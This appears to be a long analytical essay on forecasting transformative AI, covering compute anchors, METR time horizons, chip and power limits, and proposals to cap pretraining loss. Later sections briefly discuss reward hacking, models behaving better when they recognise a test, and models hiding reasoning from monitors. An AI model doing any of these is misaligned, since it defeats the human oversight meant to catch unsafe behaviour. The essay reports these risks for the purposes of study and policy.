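The middle of the combined distribution was roughly 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ FLOP, more than ten billion times GPT-3's compute, and the median date was about 2050. In 2022 Cotra moved the median date to about 2040, mainly because she thought a model able to automate AI research would be enough to lead to transformative AI, and developers could probably train one on tasks with fairly quick feedback.

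### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, rejected this approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that brains and computers work so differently that the number of operations in one doesn't indicate how many the other needs. He also expected new methods to change the amount of compute required long before the forecast date, so a calculation based on 2020 methods would apply to a machine that nobody would ever build. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar calculation in 1988 and forecast human-level AI by about 2010.

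Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors were more useful for setting bounds than for picking a year. He argued that if a brain-sized network trained with 2020 methods would work, transformative AI should arrive by the time developers can afford to train one, and better methods could only make it arrive sooner.

We can now check the estimates separately. Cotra assumed that a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, that this amount would double every two and a half years, and that the largest run would cost $1 billion in 2025. Together, these assumptions imply a largest run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. Grok 4, released that July, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is close to the forecast.

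The estimate of how fast methods would improve was much less accurate. Cotra assumed that the compute needed for a given ability would halve every two to three years, but in most later measurements it fell several-fold a year. The table shows how much compute 2020 methods would have needed to match a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in 2026.

| Fall in compute needed | Equivalent with 2020 methods, in FLOP |
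|---|---|
| By half every 2.5 years, as Cotra assumed | 5 × 10²⁷ |
| 3-fold a year | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| 10-fold a year | 10³³ |

The largest runs are still millions of times too small under Cotra's assumption, but they are within a factor of 10 to 100 of the middle of the distribution if the rate is tenfold a year. The forecast date therefore depends at least as much on premise 3 as on any assumption about brains.

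Yudkowsky was right that changing methods would make the calculation outdated. Karnofsky's reading of 2050 as an upper bound also still holds, since nothing has happened to suggest that 2050 is too early. But that bound is of little use to someone deciding what to do about 2027. Cotra, who now works at METR, no longer relies on it. She says that some of the evidence on how fast AI is speeding up AI research "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

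### From compute growth to time horizons

Recent forecasts mostly replace the brain with METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would happen to horizons if compute grew more slowly. They start from two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

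Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the efficiency of current methods, so A × C is effective compute. F can be any smooth function. The second equation describes how fast A improves. E is the compute used for experiments, λ is the benefit of adding more of it, and β is how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve.

The derivation has three steps, in which growth means the yearly change in a quantity's logarithm.

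First, the horizon's growth depends on the growth of effective compute:

growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + growth of A)

Here ε is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%.

Second, the growth of A settles at a fixed multiple of the growth of E. Dividing the second equation by A shows that A grows in proportion to E^λ ÷ A^β. If methods fall behind the experiments, this ratio rises and progress speeds up. If they get ahead, the ratio falls and progress slows down. The ratio is stable only when

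growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

Whitfill and colleagues calculate that half of any deviation disappears within months, because compute is growing so fast.

Third, suppose that training and experiments each take a constant share of research compute, so that both grow at the same rate g. Then

growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ ÷ β) × g

Horizons and compute both grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025, so ε must have been constant over that period. If ε stays constant, horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, so halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of horizons.

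The rule relates doublings of compute to doublings of the horizon. Suppose compute has grown fourfold a year, or two doublings, while horizons have doubled every seven months, or 1.71 doublings a year. Each doubling of compute then brings 0.86 doublings of the horizon.

| Compute growth per year | Horizon doublings per year | Months per horizon doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 1.71 | 7 |
| 2-fold | 0.86 | 14 |
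| 1.4-fold | 0.43 | 28 |

### The Llama and Qwen check

If ε is constant, log horizon plotted against log compute should form a straight line for models that share a recipe, and different recipes should give parallel lines. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, with 30 data points across several benchmarks. They measured the Llama horizons directly, though less carefully than METR normally does, and inferred the others from benchmark scores. A single slope for all the lines explained 90.6% of the variation within combinations of family and benchmark.

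The lines flattened slightly at the top. Meta trained all three Llama sizes on the same text, so the largest model had relatively little text for its size. When Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss, the fit rose to 94.9%. The adjusted slope is 0.454, so ten times the compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long.

Comparing models from different years gives a steeper slope. A forum post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, matched METR's horizons with Epoch AI's compute estimates and found that models with ten times the compute had horizons about five times as long. Newer models also used better methods, which probably explains why this factor is higher than 2.8. Release date predicted the horizon better than compute did. A commenter suggested that this was because METR mostly tests frontier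 models, whose compute varies less than that of models in general.

Two families are weak evidence for a law. Even after the adjustment, a slight curve fits better than a straight line (97.2%), and the curvature matters for the forecast.

### A one-month horizon in 2029 or 2033

Whitfill and colleagues estimated future compute from OpenAI's spending projections, as reported by The Information, and assumed that chips would keep getting cheaper at the same rate. On that path, compute grows at nearly its old pace until about 2028 and then slows. Models would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued.

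A rough version of the calculation gives nearly the same answer. METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Reaching a horizon of one working month, about 167 hours, would take 6.2 more doublings. At seven months per doubling, that would happen in March 2029. If compute growth instead drops from fourfold to 1.4-fold a year at the start of 2028, 4.1 doublings will be complete by then and the other 2.1 will take 28 months each, which delays the one-month horizon to late 2032.

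The delay grows with the difficulty of the milestone, because more of the doublings needed to reach a harder one fall in the slow period. A one-month horizon at 80% reliability comes seven years later than on the old trend. With the curved fit, even a one-week horizon at 50% reliability is delayed by seven years instead of two.

### If AI does the research

The second equation leaves out researchers. Whitfill and colleagues assume that only experimental compute limits progress in methods, and they acknowledge that this rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI methods faster and faster without more chips. In an appendix, they add human labour to the equation. With that change, if compute growth halves while OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

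The same appendix can show what follows if the assumption fails. With their values, research labour growing at rate l adds

0.454 × 0.95 × 0.67 × l ≈ 0.29 × l

to the growth of the horizon. If compute stopped growing altogether and staff grew 1.6-fold a year, horizons would lengthen by only about 15% a year. If AI systems raised the effective amount of labour tenfold a year instead, horizons would nearly double each year without any growth in compute for training or experiments. Should longer horizons in turn make that labour grow faster, progress would accelerate, and a forecast based on compute would miss it entirely.

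Some evidence now suggests that AI labour matters. In November 2026, METR reported that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI itself probably caused most of the acceleration, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). METR cautions that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld from publication has several plausible interpretations.

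However, AI labour also needs chips. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's use of AI agents in October at $2,400 a day at list prices, and the 90th percentile at $23,000. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute. A shortage of chips would therefore slow research done by AI as well as training runs, although better methods could get more research out of each chip.

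### Horizons that grew faster than compute

The proportionality rule soon stopped fitting the data. Horizons grew about 3.3-fold a year on the trend from 2019, but about tenfold a year from 2024. For the rule to explain this, compute growth would have had to rise from fivefold to more than 20-fold a year. It stayed at about fivefold, and OpenAI's projected spending on research compute less than doubled in 2025. Each doubling of compute therefore came with about twice as many doublings of the horizon as before.

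Reasoning training is the most natural explanation for the acceleration, because scaling it up at first added little to total compute. If so, the acceleration is temporary. After two years of doubling every three and a half months, horizons would be about ten times longer than under the old trend, and progress would then return to its earlier pace. Some forecasters expected this slowdown in 2026 or 2027.

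The latest data show no sign of it yet. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on November 20, gives new measurements from a test suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

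Measurement error might account for part of the speed-up. METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that the recent acceleration could therefore be a statistical artefact. METR had then timed people on only five of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and had estimated how long the rest would take. But noise in the estimates for the newest models cannot explain a faster trend that began in 2024, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses different tests, also rose much faster once reasoning models appeared.

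METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, and developers have worked especially hard to improve their models' performance on this kind of work. This could make time horizons grow faster than general ability, though it doesn't explain the faster rise of the broader index.

AI help with research explains the later part of the acceleration better than its start. The best models of 2024 could handle only tasks of less than an hour and are unlikely to have doubled the pace of research, though models might have done so by late 2026. Easy gains from reasoning training may have started the acceleration, and AI research labour may have sustained it as those gains ran out. Public data can't confirm this, because separating the two effects would require a developer's own figures for compute and labour.

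More training compute may also have contributed to the apparent speedup in 2026. METR's analysis of Anthropic used the company's version of the capabilities index, which includes some unreleased models. With only the public models, a single jump at Mythos, Anthropic's largest line, would fit the data about as well as a faster trend. A jump alone doesn't fit once the unreleased models are included, but *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) found that a jump at Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fits well. Mythos probably took more compute than its predecessors, so part of what looks like faster research could be the ordinary effect of a larger model.

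### Extrapolating against dates or against compute

METR plotted models' time horizons against their release dates and found that exponential growth fitted the data far better than a straight line or a hyperbola for models released up to March 2025. Plotting horizons against compute gives the same forecast as long as compute grows by the same factor every year, because its logarithm then rises by the same amount every year.

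The two methods give different forecasts when compute growth changes. In one hypothetical case, the horizon is 40 hours at the end of 2026 and has been growing tenfold a year while compute grew fivefold a year, but compute growth then falls to twofold a year.

| | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolated against dates | 40 hours | 400 hours | 4,000 hours |
| Extrapolated against compute | 40 hours | 108 hours | 290 hours |

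Because calendar time passes at a constant rate, a forecast based on dates can't reflect a slowdown in compute growth until the slowdown shows up in the horizons. A forecast based on compute can reflect it before then, provided that compute drives the trend.

To gain this advantage, the forecaster needs compute figures for the newest models, which Costa's audit found to be largely missing, and must predict compute first. Dates are always available, and a trend over time reflects every cause of progress, known or unknown. It also shows a speed-up as soon as new models appear, whereas someone using Whitfill and colleagues' rule in early 2025 would have seen steady compute growth and expected horizons to grow steadily too.

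A date-based forecast can still be badly wrong within a year. In *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, a METR researcher recalls that the best measured horizon at the start of 2026 was about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. By November, Astra's horizon had reached about twice that.

### Limits on future compute

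Training compute cannot keep growing fivefold a year indefinitely, and the easiest limit to calculate is the length of training runs. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that runs have grown about 40% longer each year. If run length had stayed constant, training compute would have grown 3.2-fold a year since 2020 instead of 4.8-fold. A developer that trains for more than a year risks finishing with outdated methods and chips. Epoch AI's central estimate is that runs will reach one year in March 2029, but developers may stop lengthening them well before then because competitors release new models every few months.

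The supply of chips also limits growth in training compute. Epoch AI found that the computing power used for frontier runs grew about 2.4-fold a year, close to the 2.3-fold annual growth of all Nvidia computing power in the world. To grow much faster than that, successive runs would have to use an ever larger share of the world's chips, and that share will probably stop rising long before it reaches 100%.

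Putting these rates into the proportionality rule, with METR's latest doubling time as the starting point, gives the following:

| Situation | Compute growth per year | Months per horizon doubling |
|---|---|---|
| The trend continues | 4.8-fold | 3.6 |
| Runs stop getting longer | 3.2-fold | 4.9 |
| Each run also takes a constant share of chips | 2.3-fold | 6.8 |
| Chip production slows as well (illustrative) | 1.5-fold | 14 |

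A limit on the length of training runs would thus slow progress only moderately, even if progress depends on compute alone. Progress would fall below its pre-2024 pace only if the construction of chips and data centres also slowed.

Such a slowdown is plausible because the recent boom drew on spare capacity. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) notes that before ChatGPT, factories already made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to AI chips. The newsletter says the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022. Epoch AI's growth rate for Nvidia chips implies only about 35-fold growth over the same period, so either the two figures measure different things or one is wrong. Either way, manufacturers can convert existing production lines only once, and after that they have to build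 new ones.

Cost also limits how far training compute can grow. If a frontier run costs $1 billion in 2026 and the cost keeps rising 3.5-fold a year, a frontier run in 2030 will cost $150 billion. Only a few companies could raise that much, and they would need revenue on a similar scale.

Electricity supply is harder to expand quickly than spending. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade, with power and chip production as the tightest constraints. Reaching that scale by the end of 2030 would require training compute to grow about threefold a year from the level of Grok 4 in mid-2025. Even this fairly optimistic estimate implies slower growth than the fivefold a year of recent years.

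Premise 6 is better supported than premise 3. Cotra's compute forecast was accurate five years ahead, and forecasters can see the main limits on growth in advance because chip factories and power stations take years to build. They disagree about when growth will slow and by how much, but few expect fivefold growth to last through the 2030s.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The most influential current forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. Its main tool is a simulation called the AI Futures Model. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the original version predicts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, an AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters choose the time horizon they think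 such a system needs and convert it into an amount of effective compute. The simulation then estimates when developers will reach that amount, accounting for AI speeding up research along the way.

This method is close to Cotra's but uses a different anchor, which is again the weak point. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree strongly about whether horizons will grow faster and faster as effective compute rises, and the answer can change the forecast enormously. In August 2026 the group therefore added another anchor, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The group extrapolates this factor minus one, so that no help counts as zero. In an invented example, if engineers worked 1.5 times as fast and the gain doubled every six months, they would work five times as fast after 18 months.

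The forecasts have changed a lot. The December 2025 version accounted for shortages of power, data centres and chips, and gave a median of May 2031 for the Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, according to the Japanese trade journalist 一色 in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure later revised to 75%. They expected growth in training compute to slow. Even so, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, after the group shortened the doubling time it assumed for horizons.

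The forecast dates then moved earlier again after METR's findings at Anthropic. METR estimated that progress had doubled in speed and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast (about 2^0.8). Three months earlier, the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

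The update concerns a more demanding milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All its authors now expect this to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They tried several methods:

| Basis of the forecast | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
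| Recent growth in AI's "research taste" | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-up of software research per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up reported by staff | Mid-2028 |

Compute matters much less here than in Cotra's forecast. Most of these methods extend a recent trend through time, so a shortage of chips would not change their results. That simplification is reasonable over a single year, since most of the chips for 2027 are on order, but not for a forecast of 2035. The simulation still includes effective compute, but its date of February 2027 comes from the few runs that had predicted such a large speed-up. Those runs relied on combinations of assumptions that the forecasters had considered unlikely. When the forecasters also required the speed-up to have been 1.2-fold in May 2026, the predicted date moved later.

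The agreement among the methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them use data from one company, and outsiders cannot examine most of it. Mowshowitz largely accepts METR's findings, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%.

The technologist Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than on METR's tests, and that the difference is growing. OpenAI's internal data support this. Between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a curve like METR's to each month's two figures gives a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The October horizon is roughly an 18th of the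 working week METR measured for Astra, and the doubling time is about five months instead of 3.6.

The estimate is rough because each curve passes through only two points and researchers may have given the agents harder work as they improved. If it is about right, dates read off METR's chart are too early for real research. An 18-fold gap is 4.2 doublings, which would take 15 months at METR's rate and 21 months at the rate inside OpenAI.

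## Measures proposed in place of training compute

The main alternatives to training compute each account for something that the raw count omits. Effective compute adds the efficiency of the methods, and development compute adds the compute used for experiments, but both are even harder for outsiders to estimate. Other proposals measure the model itself, by how well it predicts text or performs tasks. To be worth adopting, an alternative should be better than training compute for at least one of three purposes: ranking today's models, forecasting the frontier or screening for models that deserve scrutiny.

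### OpenAI's proposal

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed pretraining loss as a common measure on November 22, 2026. Pachocki also published OpenAI's figures, although AI companies normally keep theirs secret. Under the proposal, developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until researchers reach a set milestone in monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date.

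OpenAI measures loss on code from its internal codebase. It keeps this code out of training because a model trained on it could score well from memory. OpenAI reports the loss under the name "log-perplexity". It gives approximate values for the first two models below, and 机器之心 reports the others. The last column is the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

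| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's series for METR, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

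Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's released models would go from 0.761 to 0.70 in about five months at the new rate, compared with nearly three years at the old rate.

Nobody knows which abilities those would be, as Pachocki acknowledges. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, but someone looking at the curve in 2025 could not have known that this would happen at 0.76 rather than 0.85. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same point in a comment that thezvi quotes. The match between loss and mathematical ability could also be partly a coincidence, since almost everything about the models improved over the same years. Loss therefore gives forecasters another curve to extend, but no reliable way to predict which abilities a model will have at a given point on it.

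Converting a fall in loss into compute is harder still because OpenAI doesn't know its test's floor, which is the loss a perfect model would still have. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 13% of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.30, but 38% if it is 0.60. With the exponent from Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected formula, the 13% reduction would be equivalent to using about twice the compute, and the 38% reduction to using about 14 times as much. That exponent comes from other text, so these multiples are only illustrative, but the same step on OpenAI's chart could represent very different amounts of progress.

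### Why loss reflects efficiency

Loss is a better measure than raw compute because it reflects what pre-training achieved instead of how many operations it took. In the corrected formula, a well-balanced run of 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP ends with a loss 0.157 above the floor. If a developer finds a recipe ten times as efficient and repeats the run with the same compute, the loss ends about 0.104 above the floor, the same as if the developer had used the original recipe with ten times the compute.

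Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that loss is a better guide than compute. In 机器之心's account of the reply to OpenAI, Kaplan argues that better methods have driven most recent gains, and that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP on any one run. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, likewise called loss a much better basis for limits than compute.

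Anthropic published its own series with the reply. The ability scores below come from the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Fable 5.2 came out on November 9, according to Anthropic's announcement.

| Claude model | Month in 2026 | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Unreleased | August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
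| Opus 5.5 | September | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased | September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | November | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased | November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The model with the lower loss has the higher ability score in 20 of the 21 pairs. In the remaining pair, the unreleased August model has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but also a lower score. Loss ranks these models well, but release dates do about as well, since the later model scores higher in 17 of the 18 pairs from different months.

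Opus is a smaller model line than Fable, yet Opus 5.5 has a lower loss and a higher score than Fable 5.1. In a reply to backslashN on LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov suspects that Opus 5.5 benefited from new methods equivalent to about three times the compute. If so, ranking the two models by FLOP might well have put them in the wrong order. Anthropic hasn't published the figures needed to check this.

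### GPT-4o and o3

Those Claude models all came out within six months and had broadly similar post-training. Loss is a much weaker proxy for capability when post-training differs. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) illustrates this with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3. The table adds other models from 机器之心's report. Losses are comparable only between models from the same company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
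|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although its loss is only 0.002 lower. The 22-point gap is larger than the 16-point gap between Fable 5 and Anthropic's best unreleased model. Most of it comes from reasoning training and longer thinking, neither of which lowers pretraining loss.

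The matching losses are also consistent with Epoch AI's assumptions about which models OpenAI used as the base for o1 and Anthropic for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but they don't prove those assumptions.

A regulator's loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let the more capable o3 through, as 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) points out in its summary of Kaplan's argument. A limit on raw compute would probably fail in the same way, since outside estimates give GPT-4.5 far more compute than OpenAI's reasoning models of the time. The example is therefore a reason not to rely on loss alone, but not a reason to prefer compute.

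Pachocki's partial answer is that pre-training creates a model's latent abilities, and prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning draw them out. If so, GPT-4o's underlying model could already have had many of o3's abilities in latent form, and its loss would have been a fair guide to its potential. This potential resembles the ceilings that Zhang and colleagues fitted to training compute. But a regulator looking at GPT-4o's loss in May 2024 could not have known that reinforcement learning would soon draw out another 22 points.

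The two kinds of measure also give different dates for when progress sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the public ECI began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. OpenAI's loss barely changed that year, then fell steeply in 2026. In a late-2026 entry of *nostalgebraist's Shortform* on LessWrong, nostalgebraist finds that the 2024 change was specific to OpenAI, whose ECI scores have risen at a roughly constant rate since. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar factor about a year later. nostalgebraist asks whether this was just Anthropic's own delayed gain from large-scale reasoning training rather than a sign of AI speeding up research.

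Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports an explanation that METR's staff offered on December 5 for the mismatch between OpenAI's perplexity and capability measures. Loss measures how well a model predicts each token, whereas most benchmarks let the model write thousands of tokens, and models may differ in how well they use them. OpenAI's models could have become much better at using long answers in 2024 and 2025, and then better at predicting individual tokens in 2026. Benchmark scores depend on both abilities, so they would have risen steadily throughout. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that had less review than its usual reports.

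### Tokens, test text and small samples

The losses of different companies' models are hard to compare because the companies' software splits text into tokens differently. Suppose two models read the same program. The first model's software splits it into 2,500 tokens, with an average loss of 0.80 per token, and the second's splits it into 2,000 tokens, with an average loss of 1.00. The total loss is 2,000 for both, so the models predict the program equally well, even though the second model's average loss is 25% higher.

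Dividing the total by the length of the text solves this part of the problem. Each model's loss here is 0.20 per character, or 0.29 bits per byte if every character takes one byte. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, suggested reporting bits per byte for this reason, in a statement that thezvi quotes.

OpenAI's own series may have the same flaw, because GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4. If GPT-4o's tokens are longer and OpenAI didn't correct for this, the chart understates how much GPT-4o improved.

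Measured loss also depends on the test text. A model trained on a lot of code will predict a codebase well but may not have more medical knowledge, and Lourie and colleagues found that which of two training datasets was better depended on the text used to measure loss. Pachocki concedes that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Anthropic measures loss on different data and in different units, so only the shapes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's curves are comparable. Fable 5.2's lower loss (0.237, against 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra) is therefore not evidence that it predicts text better.

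Microsoft has shown that a direct comparison is possible. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text, using the same tokens, and got 0.819, close to the result for the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. Suleyman called this access a special case. A test shared across the industry would also have to be kept secret from the people who assemble training data.

Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. thezvi, who reports this, doubts it but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small. A small sample makes each value less precise, but every model is tested on the same passages, so an unusually easy or difficult set would shift all the values in the same direction and would not easily bend the curve. A narrow sample is more worrying, because if OpenAI's recent training data happened to contain more code in the style of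 its own codebase, the loss on this test would fall faster than the loss on text in general.

Anthropic's series, which uses different text, shows a smaller bend than OpenAI's. The loss of released Claude models fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.279 in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. From Mythos Preview in April 2026 (0.250) to Fable 5.2 in November, it fell at about 0.022 a year, or 0.043 with the best unreleased model as the end point. The 2026 part of the curve is thus only 1.3 to 2.4 times as steep as the earlier part, though 机器之心 describes it as much steeper. Much of OpenAI's sevenfold change may therefore be specific to its test or its research programme.

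### What developers might do under a limit

Kaplan accepts loss as a research tool and an early warning, but argues that it would make a poor limit because it misses reinforcement learning and is easy to manipulate. The second problem is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people have a reason to influence it.

Developers under a limit would want their loss to look worse than it is. According to 机器之心, Kaplan lists several ways to do this without weakening the finished model: changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pre-training, adding training goals besides predicting the next token, or letting the format of the test text differ from what the model is used to. These changes would not hurt sales, because customers don't pay for a low loss. To lower a model's score on an index like the ECI, however, a developer would have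 to sell a worse product or lie about it, and auditors could catch that lie more easily than an inflated loss.

Judging by Nesov's comments, both companies probably continue pre-training some models after finishing the first version. Those models would have no single final loss, so a rule based on final loss would also have to specify which version counts.

A limit on loss would also encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning. They could take a smaller pre-trained model and train it much more on tasks, or even move some ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning stage. Lorica notes that Anthropic is also concerned that developers could use the time under the limit to find better training methods. Progress might then jump once the limit was lifted.

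Kaplan thinks that heavy reinforcement learning on a weak base may be more dangerous than a strong base. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and one badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. As evidence, Kaplan gives results from automated audits of four recent models, where a lower score means less misaligned behaviour:

| Model, from smallest to largest | Misalignment score |
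|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Four models would fall in this order by chance one time in 24. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognise that it was being tested, which may be the only reason it behaved better. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. The comparison also varies the base model rather than the amount of reinforcement learning, so it doesn't directly test the effect of increasing reinforcement learning.

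OpenAI's main worry is that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan concedes this and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning when asked to. The proposed remedy is to make the monitoring models stronger too. Pachocki is less confident that such work can keep pace with a sudden acceleration in pre-training.

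Kaplan's objection about manipulation is the stronger of the two, since it doesn't depend on which kind of training is riskier. It would be weaker if outside evaluators worked inside the companies, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to allow, especially if the evaluators could choose the test text and when to measure. According to IT之家, Kaplan proposes combining loss with ability scores after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research. Developers would also wait before using a new model to build its successor.

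### Direct measures of ability

An index such as the ECI reflects everything that goes into a finished model, including post-training and thinking time. It ranks o3 and GPT-4.5 in the right order. It is also less affected by saturation than any single benchmark, because its maintainers can add harder tests as old ones stop being informative.

The drawback is that the score depends on which tests are in the index. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's software and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's public ones. The scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3 come from Anthropic's internal scale. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Anthropic's version has more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics drives the upper end of Epoch AI's. Anthropic also ran Claude in its best internal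 configuration but ran OpenAI's models as they are available to the public, which may favor Claude's scores.

Even scores on a single scale, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), are uncertain. Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro 154 points, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. At a rate of 14 points a year, that interval covers about six months of frontier progress. In November 2026, Epoch AI revised the ECI to use Bayesian statistics, which produce a range of plausible scores for each model instead of one best fit. Changes of method can shift old scores as well as new ones, so a law that set a limit in ECI points would have to name the version.

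METR's time horizon uses a unit that people understand, but the exact number of hours is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated it to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With such an error, a reported horizon of 40 hours could really be 17 or 92. That matters a great deal to a regulator who wants to set a limit at 40 hours, though little to a forecaster who extends the trend.

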